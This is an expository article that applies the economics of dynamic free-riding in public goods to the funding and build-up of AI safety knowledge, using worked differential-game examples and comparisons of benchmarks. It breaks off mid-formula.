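# Dynamic free-riding in the build-up of AI safety knowledge

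## What is dynamic free-riding, and why might it affect AI safety knowledge?

Dynamic free-riding is a problem that can arise when several parties build up something lasting that they all use over many years. Each party benefits from what the others add, so each has a reason to add less than would be best for the group. If the parties also watch how much has accumulated and adjust to it, each has a further reason to hold back, because contributing more today may lead the others to contribute less later. Economists have studied the problem mainly in relation to pollution, shared natural resources and public works. It may also apply to knowledge about how to make AI systems safe, which includes methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment), tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour (evaluations), and the tools and infrastructure that researchers share.

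### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, his neighbour Sally can also walk home by its light. Bob cannot stop her, and her using it doesn't make the street darker for him.

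A published evaluation method works in much the same way. If an AI developer publishes a way to test whether a language model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, other developers, government institutes and university groups can all use the method without leaving less of it for anyone else. Running the test still takes staff and computing power, which are scarce. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for the whole field. They describe computing power, research funding and specialised talent as rivalrous and excludable, but find that the knowledge research produces often has clear public-good characteristics.

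A good can stop being public. Radio broadcasts were a public good until technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. An evaluation method that a developer keeps secret is what economists call a club good, because many could use it at once but only the developer has access to it. Whether a piece of safety knowledge is a public good therefore depends partly on what its holder publishes and how quickly others could work it out.

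Free-riding means contributing less than is best for the group because you benefit from others' contributions anyway. David Hume wrote in his *Treatise* (1739–40) that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where nobody produces the good from cases where a few people produce too little of it. People already do AI safety research, so the worry there is that they do too little.

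### The static model

The standard economic model of free-riding is static, meaning that everyone chooses a contribution once and nobody reacts afterwards. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) sets out a version in which each party divides its income between private spending and a contribution to the public good. Each party cares about its own private spending and the sum of all contributions, and it cannot undo what others have given.

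The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party could gain by changing only its own. A party's marginal benefit is what one more unit of the total is worth to that party, and its marginal cost is what it gives up to supply that unit. Each party keeps adding units while its marginal benefit exceeds its marginal cost, and stops when the two are equal. It does not take into account what the unit is worth to everyone else.

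For the group the sum is different. All the parties enjoy the same unit, so the unit is worth the total of their marginal benefits. The efficient level, the total that maximises the contributors' combined payoff, lies where this sum equals the cost of one more unit. With n identical parties, a benefit B(G) from the total G and a unit cost c, the two conditions are:

- Equilibrium: B′(G) = c
- Efficient level: n × B′(G) = c

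Here B′(G) stands for the marginal benefit, the slope of the benefit curve at G.

In this example, three identical parties each get a benefit of 4√G from a total contribution of G, and each unit costs its contributor 1. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, used this benefit function for groups of three in a laboratory experiment that ran over many rounds. The static case collapses their game into a single round. Each party's marginal benefit is 2/√G, so each stops contributing when 2/√G = 1, which gives √G = 2 and an equilibrium total of 4. The group as a whole should continue until 3 × 2/√G = 1, which gives √G = 6 and an efficient total of 36.

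| | Equilibrium | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|
| Total, G | 4 | 36 |
| Contribution of each party (equal shares) | 1.33 | 12 |
| Benefit to each party | 8 | 24 |
| Payoff of each party after its contribution | 6.67 | 12 |
| Combined payoff | 20 | 36 |

When the total is 4 units, a fifth would raise each party's benefit from 8 to about 8.94. That gain of 0.94 is less than the 1 that the unit costs to supply, so no party supplies it, even though the three together would gain about 2.83.

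The total reaches only a ninth of the efficient level, but the parties collect 20 of the 36 available units of payoff. The loss in payoff is proportionally smaller than the shortfall in the total because the first units are the most valuable, and somebody does supply those. A party facing a total of zero would gain 4 from the first unit and give up 1 to supply it, so it would contribute even if nobody else did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do.

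The size of the shortfall depends on the shape of the benefit curve and the number of parties. If each party's benefit were 4 times the natural logarithm of G, the equilibrium total would still be 4, but the efficient total would be 12. With the square-root benefit, ten parties would still provide 4, while the efficient total would rise to 400. The equilibrium total doesn't change with the number of parties because, as Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012) point out in *The Free Rider Problem*, the static total equals what a single party would choose alone. Extra beneficiaries make the good more valuable to the group but don't give any party a stronger reason to contribute.

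### Why one party's unit replaces another's

Each party in the example wants the total to reach 4 but would rather the others supplied it. Its best contribution is therefore 4 minus whatever the others give, or nothing if they already give 4 or more. If the three parties start at 1.33 each and a new law obliges one of them to give 2.33, the other two cut their combined contribution by one unit, and the total returns to 4. Similarly, if an outside donor gives 3 units, the three parties supply only 1 between them. The donor can raise the total only by giving more than 4, in which case the three parties contribute nothing.

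The same logic does not determine who contributes. Equal shares are one equilibrium, but in another, one party supplies all 4 units and gets a payoff of 4, while the others supply nothing and get 8 each. A party would therefore benefit if it could convince the others that it would never contribute.

When others contribute more, a party may cut its own contribution by less than the increase. In Cornes and Hartley's general model, this happens because a party treats others' contributions as an addition to its own income and may want to spend part of that addition on the public good. In large groups, these cuts still offset most of any increase. If each of ten contributors would devote half of any extra income to the public good, giving one of them an extra unit of income raises the total by only one eleventh of a unit. With a hundred contributors, it raises the total by 1/101 of a unit. Moving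 income from one contributor to another does not change the total, provided that both still contribute afterwards.

Unequal stakes change the outcome more. Suppose one of the three parties has a benefit of 8√G while the other two keep 4√G. The first party now wants a total of 16 and supplies all of it. The other two want a total of only 4, so they contribute nothing. The good is still underprovided, since the efficient total is 64, but the parties now provide four times as much as when their stakes were equal. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when one member gains enough to provide the good regardless of what the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might be in that member's position with AI safety, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that uncoordinated action by such powers could also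 contribute to a race between them.

All of this assumes that contributions are interchangeable, whoever makes them. That assumption fits well when two teams write nearly identical tests for the same dangerous ability, but poorly when one team builds on another's published method, because the first contribution then makes the second more worthwhile.

### What changes when contributions last

The static model covers a single period, but most public goods take years to build and serve people for years afterwards. The stock of a public good is the amount that exists at a given time, such as all usable safety knowledge. The flow is the amount contributors add in a year. Depreciation is the rate at which the stock loses usefulness, for example because a safety method stops working on newer models. If a stock of 100 units loses a tenth of its usefulness each year, contributors must add 10 units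 a year to keep it at 100. A stock is in a steady state when it stays constant because new contributions exactly offset depreciation.

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. A party with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 counts a benefit one year away at 90 per cent of its value, and a benefit two years away at 81 per cent. The more heavily a party discounts, the less it values today what a contribution will still provide in ten years, and the less reason it has to care how others will have responded by then.

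Suppose that contributions last and everyone can see the total. A developer is deciding whether to release a set of evaluation tools this year, and a government institute plans to pay for similar tools next year if the available ones still seem inadequate. If the developer releases its tools, the institute will find most of the gap filled and keep its money. The developer will then have paid for tools that it would have received free a year later, and will have gained only the year in between. A developer that foresees this has a reason to wait, in addition to the ordinary reason that most of the benefit goes to others. The extra reason disappears if the institute would instead spend the money on another safety problem that matters just as much to the developer.

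Dynamic free-riding is this second kind of restraint, in which a party holds back now because a larger stock would lead others to contribute less later. Battaglini and colleagues describe it as crowding out future investment, which adds to the familiar static problem. Its strength depends on how the other parties decide what to contribute, and there are two main cases in the theory.

A committed plan, or open-loop strategy, is a schedule of contributions that a party fixes at the start and does not revise as the stock changes. If the institute has signed a five-year contract to spend a set amount on evaluation tools each year, the developer's release will not alter that spending. The developer still ignores the benefit to others, so the static problem remains, but it does not have to worry that the institute will respond to its release by spending less.

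A stock-dependent strategy, also called a Markov or feedback strategy, sets each contribution according to only the current stock. An institute that reviews the available tools every year and funds whatever still looks inadequate follows such a strategy. If the strategy prescribes less money when the stock is larger, the developer's release reduces the institute's later spending. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, found that free-riding gets worse when contributions respond to the observed total and nobody can commit.

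Credible commitments may be hard to obtain in AI policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on others' safety investments and the inability to make credible promises of cooperation among the obstacles to collective action. It cites a 2023 United States order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, a requirement that ended when the administration changed. A contributor who expects such reversals would be unwise to treat another party's announced spending as fixed.

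Yet the outcome is not necessarily worse without commitment. Parties following a stock-dependent rule ignore who contributed in the past, so they cannot reward or punish one another for it. If they meet repeatedly, they can use other strategies, such as continuing to contribute only while the others do. Battaglini and colleagues note that such strategies could in principle overcome both the static and the dynamic problem. Even under stock-dependent rules, their 2012 model, which allows contributors to take back what they have put in, has many possible steady states, some below the level that one party would reach alone and others above it.

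### Who could add to the stock of safety knowledge

The potential contributors are AI developers, states, universities and research institutes, and philanthropic funders. Many already help fund shared projects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and the institute later announced another £12 million and new partners. The early contributions evidently did not prevent later ones, but the totals don't show how much each backer would have given without the others.

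In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and a few very wealthy individuals among the field's private funders, and suspects that much of their wealth depends on the fortunes of AI companies. If so, a fall in those companies' value could reduce several contributions at once, however much safety knowledge has already been built up.

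Safety knowledge is plausibly the kind of stock these models describe. Much of it is useful to people who did not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers and the large upfront costs of basic research probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. Safety knowledge also lasts beyond the year someone produces it, though perhaps not for long. The UK AI Security Institute warns that methods suited to today's models may fail on later ones. Because researchers publish many of their results, other contributors can see roughly what already exists.

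The free-riding model does not fit all AI safety knowledge equally well. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, which gives companies and states a reason to keep them private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawn up by researchers from several countries, points to research products and information that competing developers may share out of self-interest. This weakens the case for expecting a severe shortfall in such knowledge.

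Safety knowledge also differs from the care that a company takes with its own products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on making their systems safe, which could make responsible development a collective action problem. They were mainly concerned with how each company builds and tests its own systems. Customers, courts and regulators can reward such care or punish its absence, though imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. For example, an AI-generated intimate image harms the person whose likeness it uses, not the developer. A company that tests its own model more carefully reduces such harms, but it adds to the stock of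 knowledge on which others can free-ride only if it also publishes a better way of testing that helps its rivals reduce them.

The static model already implies that the parties will supply too little of this knowledge. The open question is whether they supply even less because the knowledge accumulates and others can respond to it. Answering it requires holding the lifetime of the knowledge fixed and comparing how much the parties would accumulate under committed plans with how much they would accumulate if each adjusted to the stock. If the second amount is smaller, dynamic free-riding has deepened the shortfall. Comparing today's spending with the numbers 4 and 36 would not be enough, because a unit that stays useful for years is worth more than one that can be used only once, so the efficient level is higher.

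## Why do expected future contributions weaken effort today?

Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* makes that comparison with a differential game, a game in continuous time in which the players' choices change a stock that affects all their payoffs. As Dockner and Nishimura describe it in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, the players invest in a public stock of capital and benefit from its current size, and their costs rise with the square of what they invest. According to Marsiliani and Renström's *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy*, players who commit to a plan settle below the efficient level, and players who adjust their investment to the current stock settle lower still. Fershtman and Nitzan explain the extra loss by noting that contributors can free-ride on others' future contributions as well as their current ones.

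### The game

Suppose that n identical parties build up a stock x. Party i adds uᵢ units a year, and the stock depreciates at the rate δ, so the stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ − δx

Each party's yearly payoff is its benefit from the whole stock minus the cost of its own contribution:

ax − (b/2)x² − (c/2)u²

The marginal benefit of the stock is a − bx. It falls steadily from a, when there is no stock, to zero at a stock of a/b, beyond which more would be worth nothing. The marginal cost of contributing is cu, so doubling a yearly contribution quadruples its total cost. A research team might face costs like these if growing quickly meant hiring less and less experienced people. Rising marginal costs give each party a reason to spread its work over many years instead of doing it all at once.

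Each party discounts the future at the rate r, so a benefit t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its value.

The first example has five parties, with a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 1, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. Adding to the stock is then worthwhile until it reaches 100 units, and the stock loses usefulness at a rate of 20 per cent a year. These values keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for AI safety research.

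### The efficient level and committed plans

Suppose the stock is steady at x and one party adds one extra unit. The unit initially gives that party a benefit of a − bx a year. The unit fades at the rate δ and the party discounts future benefits at the rate r, so the benefit after t years is worth e^(−(r+δ)t) times the initial benefit. Adding up all future years gives a total value of (a − bx)/(r + δ). In the illustration r + δ is 0.25, so the extra unit is worth four times its initial annual benefit.

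For the group, the unit is worth n times as much, because all the parties use it. The efficient plan therefore has each party contribute until its marginal cost equals n(a − bx)/(r + δ), or

cu(r + δ) = n(a − bx)

In a steady state the contributions exactly replace what the stock loses, so nu = δx. Substituting u = δx/n gives

x = n²a / (n²b + cδ(r + δ))

With the illustrative numbers, the efficient stock is 25/0.30, or 83.3. It is below 100 because the last few units would take more effort to maintain than they are worth.

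Under committed plans, each party takes the others' schedules as given. Its extra unit adds to whatever they were going to contribute, but it counts only its own benefit. The factor n drops out of the condition:

cu(r + δ) = a − bx

The steady state becomes x = na / (nb + cδ(r + δ)), which is 5/0.10, or 50. At that stock, the marginal benefit is 0.5 a year, so a lasting unit is worth 2 to the party that adds it. Each party contributes 2 units a year, at which point its marginal cost is also 2. Together the five parties add 10 units a year, which replaces the 10 units that a stock of 50 loses annually.

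The gap between 83.3 and 50 is the familiar static free-rider problem in a setting where contributions last. Marsiliani and Renström cite a result by Itaya and Shimomura (2001) that supports this reading. When contributors commit to their plans in advance, the steady-state condition is almost the same as the equilibrium condition of a static game.

De Zeeuw (2024), in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications*, obtains corresponding conditions for countries emitting a pollutant that builds up over time. In his game, a country contributes by emitting less than it would if pollution did no harm, and the public good is the resulting reduction in the stock of pollution. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, confirm that a pollution model can be turned into a model of public good contributions just by changing signs. Findings about climate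 policy therefore apply to AI safety knowledge more directly than the difference in subject might suggest.

### When the others respond to the stock

Suppose that nobody can commit to future contributions and everyone sees the stock of knowledge. Each party's best choice today depends on how the others will respond, and their responses depend on the same calculation. The usual way to solve such a problem is to guess the form of the answer and check that it is consistent.

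Let V(x) be the value of the game to one party when the stock is x: the discounted sum of all its future payoffs, provided that everyone follows the equilibrium strategy. Because the payoffs are quadratic and the stock equation is linear, a natural guess is that V is quadratic too. Its slope, which is the value to the party of one more unit of stock, is then a straight line:

V′(x) = α − βx

A party contributes until its marginal cost equals this value, so cu = α − βx and its strategy is

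u = (α − βx)/c

For every extra unit in the stock, the party contributes β/c fewer units a year. It remains to find α and β.

At a discount rate of r, something worth V must yield rV a year. In this game the yield consists of the current payoff plus the gain or loss in value as the stock changes:

rV(x) = ax − (b/2)x² − (c/2)u² + V′(x)(nu − δx)

Replacing u with (α − βx)/c gives

rV(x) = ax − (b/2)x² + (2n − 1)(α − βx)²/(2c) − δx(α − βx)

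The factor 2n − 1 combines the value of all n contributions with the cost of the party's own. The equation must hold at every level of the stock, so the terms in x² on the two sides must match, and so must the terms in x:

- Terms in x²: −rβ/2 = −b/2 + (2n − 1)β²/(2c) + δβ
- Terms in x: rα = a − (2n − 1)αβ/c − δα

Rearranging them gives the two conditions that determine the strategy:

- (2n − 1)β²/c + (r + 2δ)β − b = 0
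- α = a / (r + δ + (2n − 1)β/c)

The equation for β has one positive and one negative solution, and only the positive one is relevant. With the negative one, parties would contribute more as the stock grew, and the stock would move away from its steady state instead of returning to it.

In the illustration, 9β² + 0.45β − 0.01 = 0 gives β = 1/60, and α is 1/(0.25 + 0.15) = 2.5. Each party therefore contributes 2.5 − x/60 units a year. The stock x is steady when 5(2.5 − x/60) = 0.2x, which gives x = 44.1, with each party contributing about 1.76 units a year. If four parties follow this rule, the fifth can do no better than to follow it too.

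### Reactions as extra depreciation

The fall from 50 to 44.1 reflects how the other four parties respond when one party adds an extra unit. Each contributes 1/60 of a unit less per year for as long as the unit lasts, a combined reduction of 4/60, or about 0.067. The unit itself still loses usefulness at a rate of 0.2, but the supplying party's net addition to the stock shrinks at a rate of 0.267 because the others add less than they otherwise would have.

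In general, the others' reactions act like extra depreciation of (n − 1)β/c. The condition for a steady state has the same form as under committed plans, with this term added:

cu(r + δ + (n − 1)β/c) = a − bx

The party's own later contributions do not appear in the extra term because the party chooses them so that a small change would not affect its payoff.

A stock of 50 is no longer an equilibrium when rivals respond to the stock. At that level, an extra unit is worth 0.5/0.25 = 2 to a party whose rivals have committed, but only 0.5/0.317, or about 1.58, if they respond. A party that contributes 2 units a year has a marginal cost of 2, so it cuts back. As all five parties cut back, the stock shrinks and the marginal benefit rises. The stock settles at 44.1, where the marginal benefit to each contributor equals its marginal cost, at about 1.76.

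The extra depreciation reduces only what a unit is worth to the party that contributes it, and does not increase how much of the stock the parties must replace each year. Expecting the others to react makes each party act as if it cared less about the future. These five parties have a discount rate of 5 per cent, but they reach the same steady state that five committed parties would reach with a discount rate of 11.7 per cent.

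### How much of the shortfall is dynamic

The table compares the three outcomes for the first illustration. The starting contribution is what each party contributes when there is no stock, and the payoff is what each party receives per year once the stock is steady.

| | Steady stock | Starting contribution | Steady contribution | Steady payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plan | 83.3 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 43.1 |
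| Committed plans | 50.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 35.5 |
| Stock-dependent strategies | 44.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 32.8 |

The parties end up 39.2 units short of the efficient level. Of these, 33.3 arise because each party ignores the benefit to the others, and 5.9 arise because the parties react to the stock. The second, dynamic part is 15 per cent of the shortfall but about a quarter of the lost payoff. The marginal benefit of the stock rises as the stock shrinks, so each unit lost below 50 reduces the payoff by more than each unit lost above it.

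Each party puts in less effort from the start, when the stock of safety knowledge is empty and the need is greatest. At that point it contributes 2.5 units a year instead of 2.9, because it expects whatever it builds to reduce the others' later work.

The dynamic part makes up more of the shortfall when the stock lasts longer. In a second illustration, depreciation is 0.05 instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged. The efficient stock rises to 98.0 and the stock under committed plans to 90.9. For stock-dependent strategies, 9β² + 0.15β − 0.01 = 0 gives a β of about 0.026, and the stock settles at 83.0. The dynamic part is 7.9 units of the 15.0-unit shortfall, or about half. These numbers are also illustrations, not estimates for AI.

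Other contributors' reactions matter more the longer safety methods last. With faster depreciation, these reactions add 0.067 to a combined rate of discounting and depreciation of 0.25, an increase of about a quarter. With slower depreciation, they add 0.104 to a combined rate of 0.10, more than doubling it. If safety methods stop working within a year or two, a contributor has little to lose from how others will respond in five years.

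The shortfall is smaller when knowledge is more durable. Between the two illustrations, the static part shrinks from 33.3 units to 7.1, while the dynamic part grows only from 5.9 to 7.9. When the stock lasts longer, the parties reach 85 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 53 per cent before. Each party loses only about 3 per cent of the efficient payoff in the steady state, and most of that loss is dynamic.

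The number of parties matters as well:

| Parties | Depreciation | Efficient stock | Committed plans | Stock-dependent strategies | Dynamic share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 44.4 | 28.6 | 27.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 44.1 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 95.2 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 52% |

With only one party, there is nobody to free-ride on, and de Zeeuw shows that the three outcomes coincide. With more parties, more rivals react to each unit and the dynamic share rises. The stock also grows with the number of parties in these examples, unlike in the static example with a constant cost per unit, because five parties that each do a moderate amount of work can supply a unit at a lower cost than one party that does everything.

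An additional contributor can nevertheless lower the stock. With a discount rate of 0.01, depreciation of 0.02, and a, b and c as before, a single party would maintain a stock of 94.3. Two committed parties would maintain 97.1, but two parties that respond to the stock maintain only 92.6. They maintain less than a single party because each expects the other's reaction to add 0.05 to the combined discount and depreciation rate of 0.03, which cuts the value of a lasting unit by more than half at any given stock.

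Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2019), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Climate Change Mitigation with Endogenous Number of Contributors*, found the same possibility in a related model of emission cuts, and showed that it cannot occur in the static version of their model, whatever the parameter values. Marsiliani and Renström likewise gave an example in which provision rises with the size of a small population and falls with the size of a large one.

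### The assumptions behind the result

The dynamic part of the shortfall arises only if the parties can see the stock, cannot commit, and contribute less as the stock grows. If any of these conditions fails, the extra term (n − 1)β/c disappears or changes sign.

Parties can respond to the stock of safety knowledge only if they can observe it. Keeping methods secret would not solve the free-riding problem, however, because no one else could use them.

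De Zeeuw illustrates the role of commitment with a game in which two players each act in two successive stages and try to keep their costs low. If they choose their second actions after seeing the first stage, each has a cost of 4. If they commit to both actions at the start, the first player's cost is 3 and the second's is 2. Without commitment, the first player could cut its cost from 3 to 2 by changing its opening move, because the second player would then respond differently in the next stage. When the second player has committed, the same change raises the first player's cost to 4. Commitment leaves both better off because neither can take advantage of the other's later reaction.

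Committed plans, however, are not robust to unforeseen shocks, a point Jaakkola and Wagener make about such plans in general. Responding to the stock weakens effort in normal times, but it also helps rebuild the stock after a setback. Suppose that a new generation of AI models suddenly makes 20 units of existing safety methods useless. In the first illustration, parties that respond to the stock would each raise their contributions at once from 1.76 to 2.10 units a year, and would make up half of the loss in about two and a half years. Parties that kept to their committed plans would still contribute 2 units each a year and would need about three and a half years. They would also have good reason to abandon those plans.

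De Zeeuw asks why players who can observe the stock would not reconsider their plans, and why others would not expect them to. He leaves some room for committed plans, since observing the stock, processing the information and revising a strategy may all take effort or money. A funder that reviews its safety spending only every five years behaves much like a committed party between reviews, even if it has signed no agreement.

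The parties contribute less as the stock grows because each further unit is worth less than the one before. If b were zero, every unit would be equally valuable, so β would also be zero and nobody would react to the stock. Committed plans and linear stock-dependent strategies would lead to the same outcome, leaving only the static shortfall. How strongly dynamic free-riding affects safety knowledge therefore depends heavily on whether a good new method makes the next one less urgent.

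The effect reverses when others respond to a larger stock by contributing more. Dockner and Nishimura studied a case in which every unit costs the same and the good is not valuable enough for any single party to pay for it. Nobody contributes under committed plans, but when strategies depend on the stock, there is an equilibrium in which everybody contributes and the stock can even reach the efficient level. The extra term works like a subsidy in that equilibrium, because a larger stock leads the others to contribute more. Marsiliani and Renström found a similar reversal in an economy where people save as well as contribute: the loss of commitment lowers provision if people spend more on private consumption as they grow richer, and raises it if they spend less.

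Some other simplifications matter less. The model assumes that everyone can predict the stock exactly, but *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods with uncertainty* adds random disturbances to the stock. When the size of the disturbances depends on the current stock, the same type of strategy results in principle. Whether parties can withdraw their contributions matters in some other models, but in the first illustration the rule 2.5 − x/60 calls for a withdrawal only at stocks above 150.

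The restriction to straight-line (linear) strategies matters more. Colombo and colleagues note that the linear strategy is only one of infinitely many that satisfy the equation for the value function, and that economists often choose it because they can write down the resulting payoffs exactly. According to Jaakkola and Wagener, the linear equilibrium of the pollution game gives players poor incentives because each tries to exploit the others' tendency to emit less when the stock of pollution is higher. They also found nonlinear equilibria in which the players do better.

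## Is the dynamic shortfall always worse than the static one?

The dynamic shortfall is not always worse. In the five-party example, parties that respond to the stock settle at 44.1 units, compared with 50 under committed plans. But this ranking depends on the parties using straight-line strategies and on one meaning of "static". With other strategies, the same parties can reach well above 50, and even 44.1 compares fairly well with other benchmarks.

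### What counts as the static outcome

The most literal static benchmark is a game that lasts one year, in which five parties with the same benefits and costs as before each contribute once to a good that disappears at the end of the year. They supply 4.8 units, which is 24 per cent of the efficient level of 20. When the same parties build a lasting stock and respond to it, they reach 53 per cent. The dynamic shortfall is smaller by this measure, but mostly because modest contributions add up when they last, whether or not anyone reacts to them.

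Committed plans are a better benchmark because the good lasts equally long on both sides of the comparison. The steady-state condition for committed plans also nearly matches that of a static game, as Itaya and Shimomura found in *A dynamic conjectural variations model in the private provision of public goods* (2001).

In the quadratic example, discounting accounts for the difference. In the static version, each party chooses a constant yearly contribution once and cares only about the stock that eventually results. One more unit a year raises that stock by 1/δ units, so each party contributes until cuδ = a − bx. Under committed plans, the condition is cu(r + δ) = a − bx. The two conditions are identical when the discount rate, r, is zero. At 5 per cent, the static version gives a stock of 55.6 and the committed plans give 50.

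A third possible benchmark is what one party would build if the others did not exist, which is 16.7 units here.

| Setting | Stock | Efficient level for five parties | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good that lasts one year | 4.8 | 20.0 | 24% |
| One party alone | 16.7 | 83.3 | 20% |
| Constant contribution chosen once | 55.6 | 86.2 | 64% |
| Committed plans | 50.0 | 83.3 | 60% |
| Linear stock-dependent strategies | 44.1 | 83.3 | 53% |

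### When a group builds less than one party would

Battaglini and colleagues credit Fershtman and Nitzan with the first equilibrium in which a group ends up with a smaller stock than one member would build alone. The five-party example gives the opposite result because of a difference in costs. The group ends up with a stock of 44.1, far more than the 16.7 that one member would build alone.

In Battaglini and colleagues' model, marginal cost is constant, so the static total is only what one party would choose alone, and any further restraint takes the group below that level. In Fershtman and Nitzan's model, marginal cost rises with the amount each party adds, so sharing the work lowers it. To maintain 44.1 units, one party would have to add 8.8 units a year at a marginal cost of 8.8, while five parties would each add about 1.8 at a marginal cost of about 1.8.

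With n parties, sharing the work cuts each one's marginal cost to an nth of what a lone party would face at the same stock. Reactions work against this by raising the rate at which a unit loses value to its contributor, from r + δ to r + δ + (n − 1)β/c. The group falls below the lone party if the second rate is more than n times the first, which happens exactly when

β/c > r + δ

For every extra unit in the stock, each rival must therefore cut its yearly contribution by more than the combined rate of discounting and depreciation, r + δ. In the five-party example, β/c is 0.017 and r + δ is 0.25, so the condition fails. Marginal costs would have to rise nearly seventy times more slowly for it to hold. The condition holds in the earlier example in which a second party lowers the stock, where β/c is 0.05 and r + δ is 0.03.

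Substituting the equation for β into this condition shows that, with quadratic costs, two parties can do worse than one only if one party alone would reach at least five-sixths of the stock at which further units are worthless. For five parties the threshold is eleven-twelfths. Battaglini and colleagues' reading is therefore correct for some parameter values, but in those cases a single party would nearly have solved the problem alone. The danger is more serious if safety research teams can all expand at a constant cost per unit.

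### Rules under which others give more

Wirl (1996) extended Fershtman and Nitzan's model to nonlinear strategies, in an article with the same main title, *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*. Dockner and Nishimura report that these strategies leave everyone better off than the linear one. Battaglini and colleagues say that Wirl did not solve explicitly for the strategies, which makes it hard to draw clear conclusions about the resulting stock.

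The quadratic example shows how the improvement can arise. Let R be the number of units that the other parties together add each year in response to one extra unit in the stock. The condition for a steady state is then

cu(r + δ − R) = a − bx

Under committed plans, R is zero. In the linear equilibrium it is −0.067, because the other four parties cut back when one party contributes more. Economists call such contributions strategic substitutes. If R is positive, one party's contribution leads the others to contribute more, and the contributions are strategic complements.

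Suppose that R is 0.083. The five parties can then maintain 60 units by contributing 2.4 each per year. An extra unit is at first worth 0.4 a year to the party that adds it, and its value fades at 0.167 a year instead of 0.25, because the others' additional work partly makes up for depreciation and discounting. Its total value is therefore 0.4/0.167, or 2.4, which equals the marginal cost, so no party wants to change its contribution.

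| Steady stock | Others' yearly response to one extra unit (R) | Steady payoff of each party |
|---|---|---|
| 44.1 (linear strategies) | −0.067 | 32.8 |
| 50.0 (committed plans) | 0 | 35.5 |
| 60.0 | +0.083 | 39.1 |
| 73.5 | +0.160 | 42.2 |
| 83.3 (efficient plan) | – | 43.1 |

The response cannot be much stronger than in the fourth row, where the five parties together add 0.2 units a year for each extra unit in the stock, exactly matching depreciation. With a stronger response, a small disturbance would send the stock away from its steady level. The limit of 73.5 rises as the parties become more patient, and it would equal the efficient level if they did not discount at all.

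The benefit curve is the same in every row, with further units worth less than earlier ones. The parties in the third and fourth rows contribute more as the stock grows only because each expects the others to do so. Two AI developers could behave this way even if their safety methods were close duplicates, provided that each treated a larger shared stock as a signal to keep investing.

The analysis so far covers only behaviour near the steady state. A complete strategy must also specify what everyone would do at every other level of the stock, since a party deciding whether to deviate must know what would follow. Itaya and Shimomura found that nonlinear strategies could produce matching behaviour, in which others respond to a contribution by contributing too, but they had to restrict the range of the stock. Rowat, in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, gives a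 condition under which a two-player game has a continuum of nonlinear equilibria that cover the whole range.

Jaakkola and Wagener fill the gap more generally by allowing contributions to jump when the stock crosses a threshold. In their pollution game, the linear equilibrium gives the lowest payoff of all symmetric equilibria in which the players' payoffs have no sudden drops. In their example of five major powers that emit carbon, the linear equilibrium achieves a little over half of the gain that full cooperation would bring compared with ignoring climate damage. The best equilibrium for each starting stock achieves between 80 and 100 per cent of that gain.

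One of these better equilibria begins with 0.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in the atmosphere. The countries emit heavily for 13 years, until the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes, and then immediately cut emissions to the level that holds it there. If the stock rose any further, all of them would increase emissions and the climate would drift to a much worse steady state. Each country keeps its emissions low to avoid triggering this. In a public-good version, parties would maintain a high stock because they expect that if one of them lapsed, all of them would contribute less.

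Such a rule responds only to the stock, so it treats a setback that nobody caused the same way as shirking. If a new generation of AI models made many safety methods useless, parties following the rule might spend less just when the need had increased. Jaakkola and Wagener conjecture that their equilibria would survive small random disturbances, with smoother responses in place of the jumps, but leave the proof to later work.

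### An efficient stock that the parties may never reach

Dockner and Nishimura find a more extreme reversal, in which parties that contribute nothing under committed plans can sustain the efficient stock when they don't commit. Their model has discrete periods, each unit costs 1, and a unit contributed in one period becomes useful in the next. Parties also contribute nothing in the corresponding one-shot game.

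Now let each of N parties contribute according to the rule

z(X) = [(r + δ)X − v(X) + D] / (N − 1)

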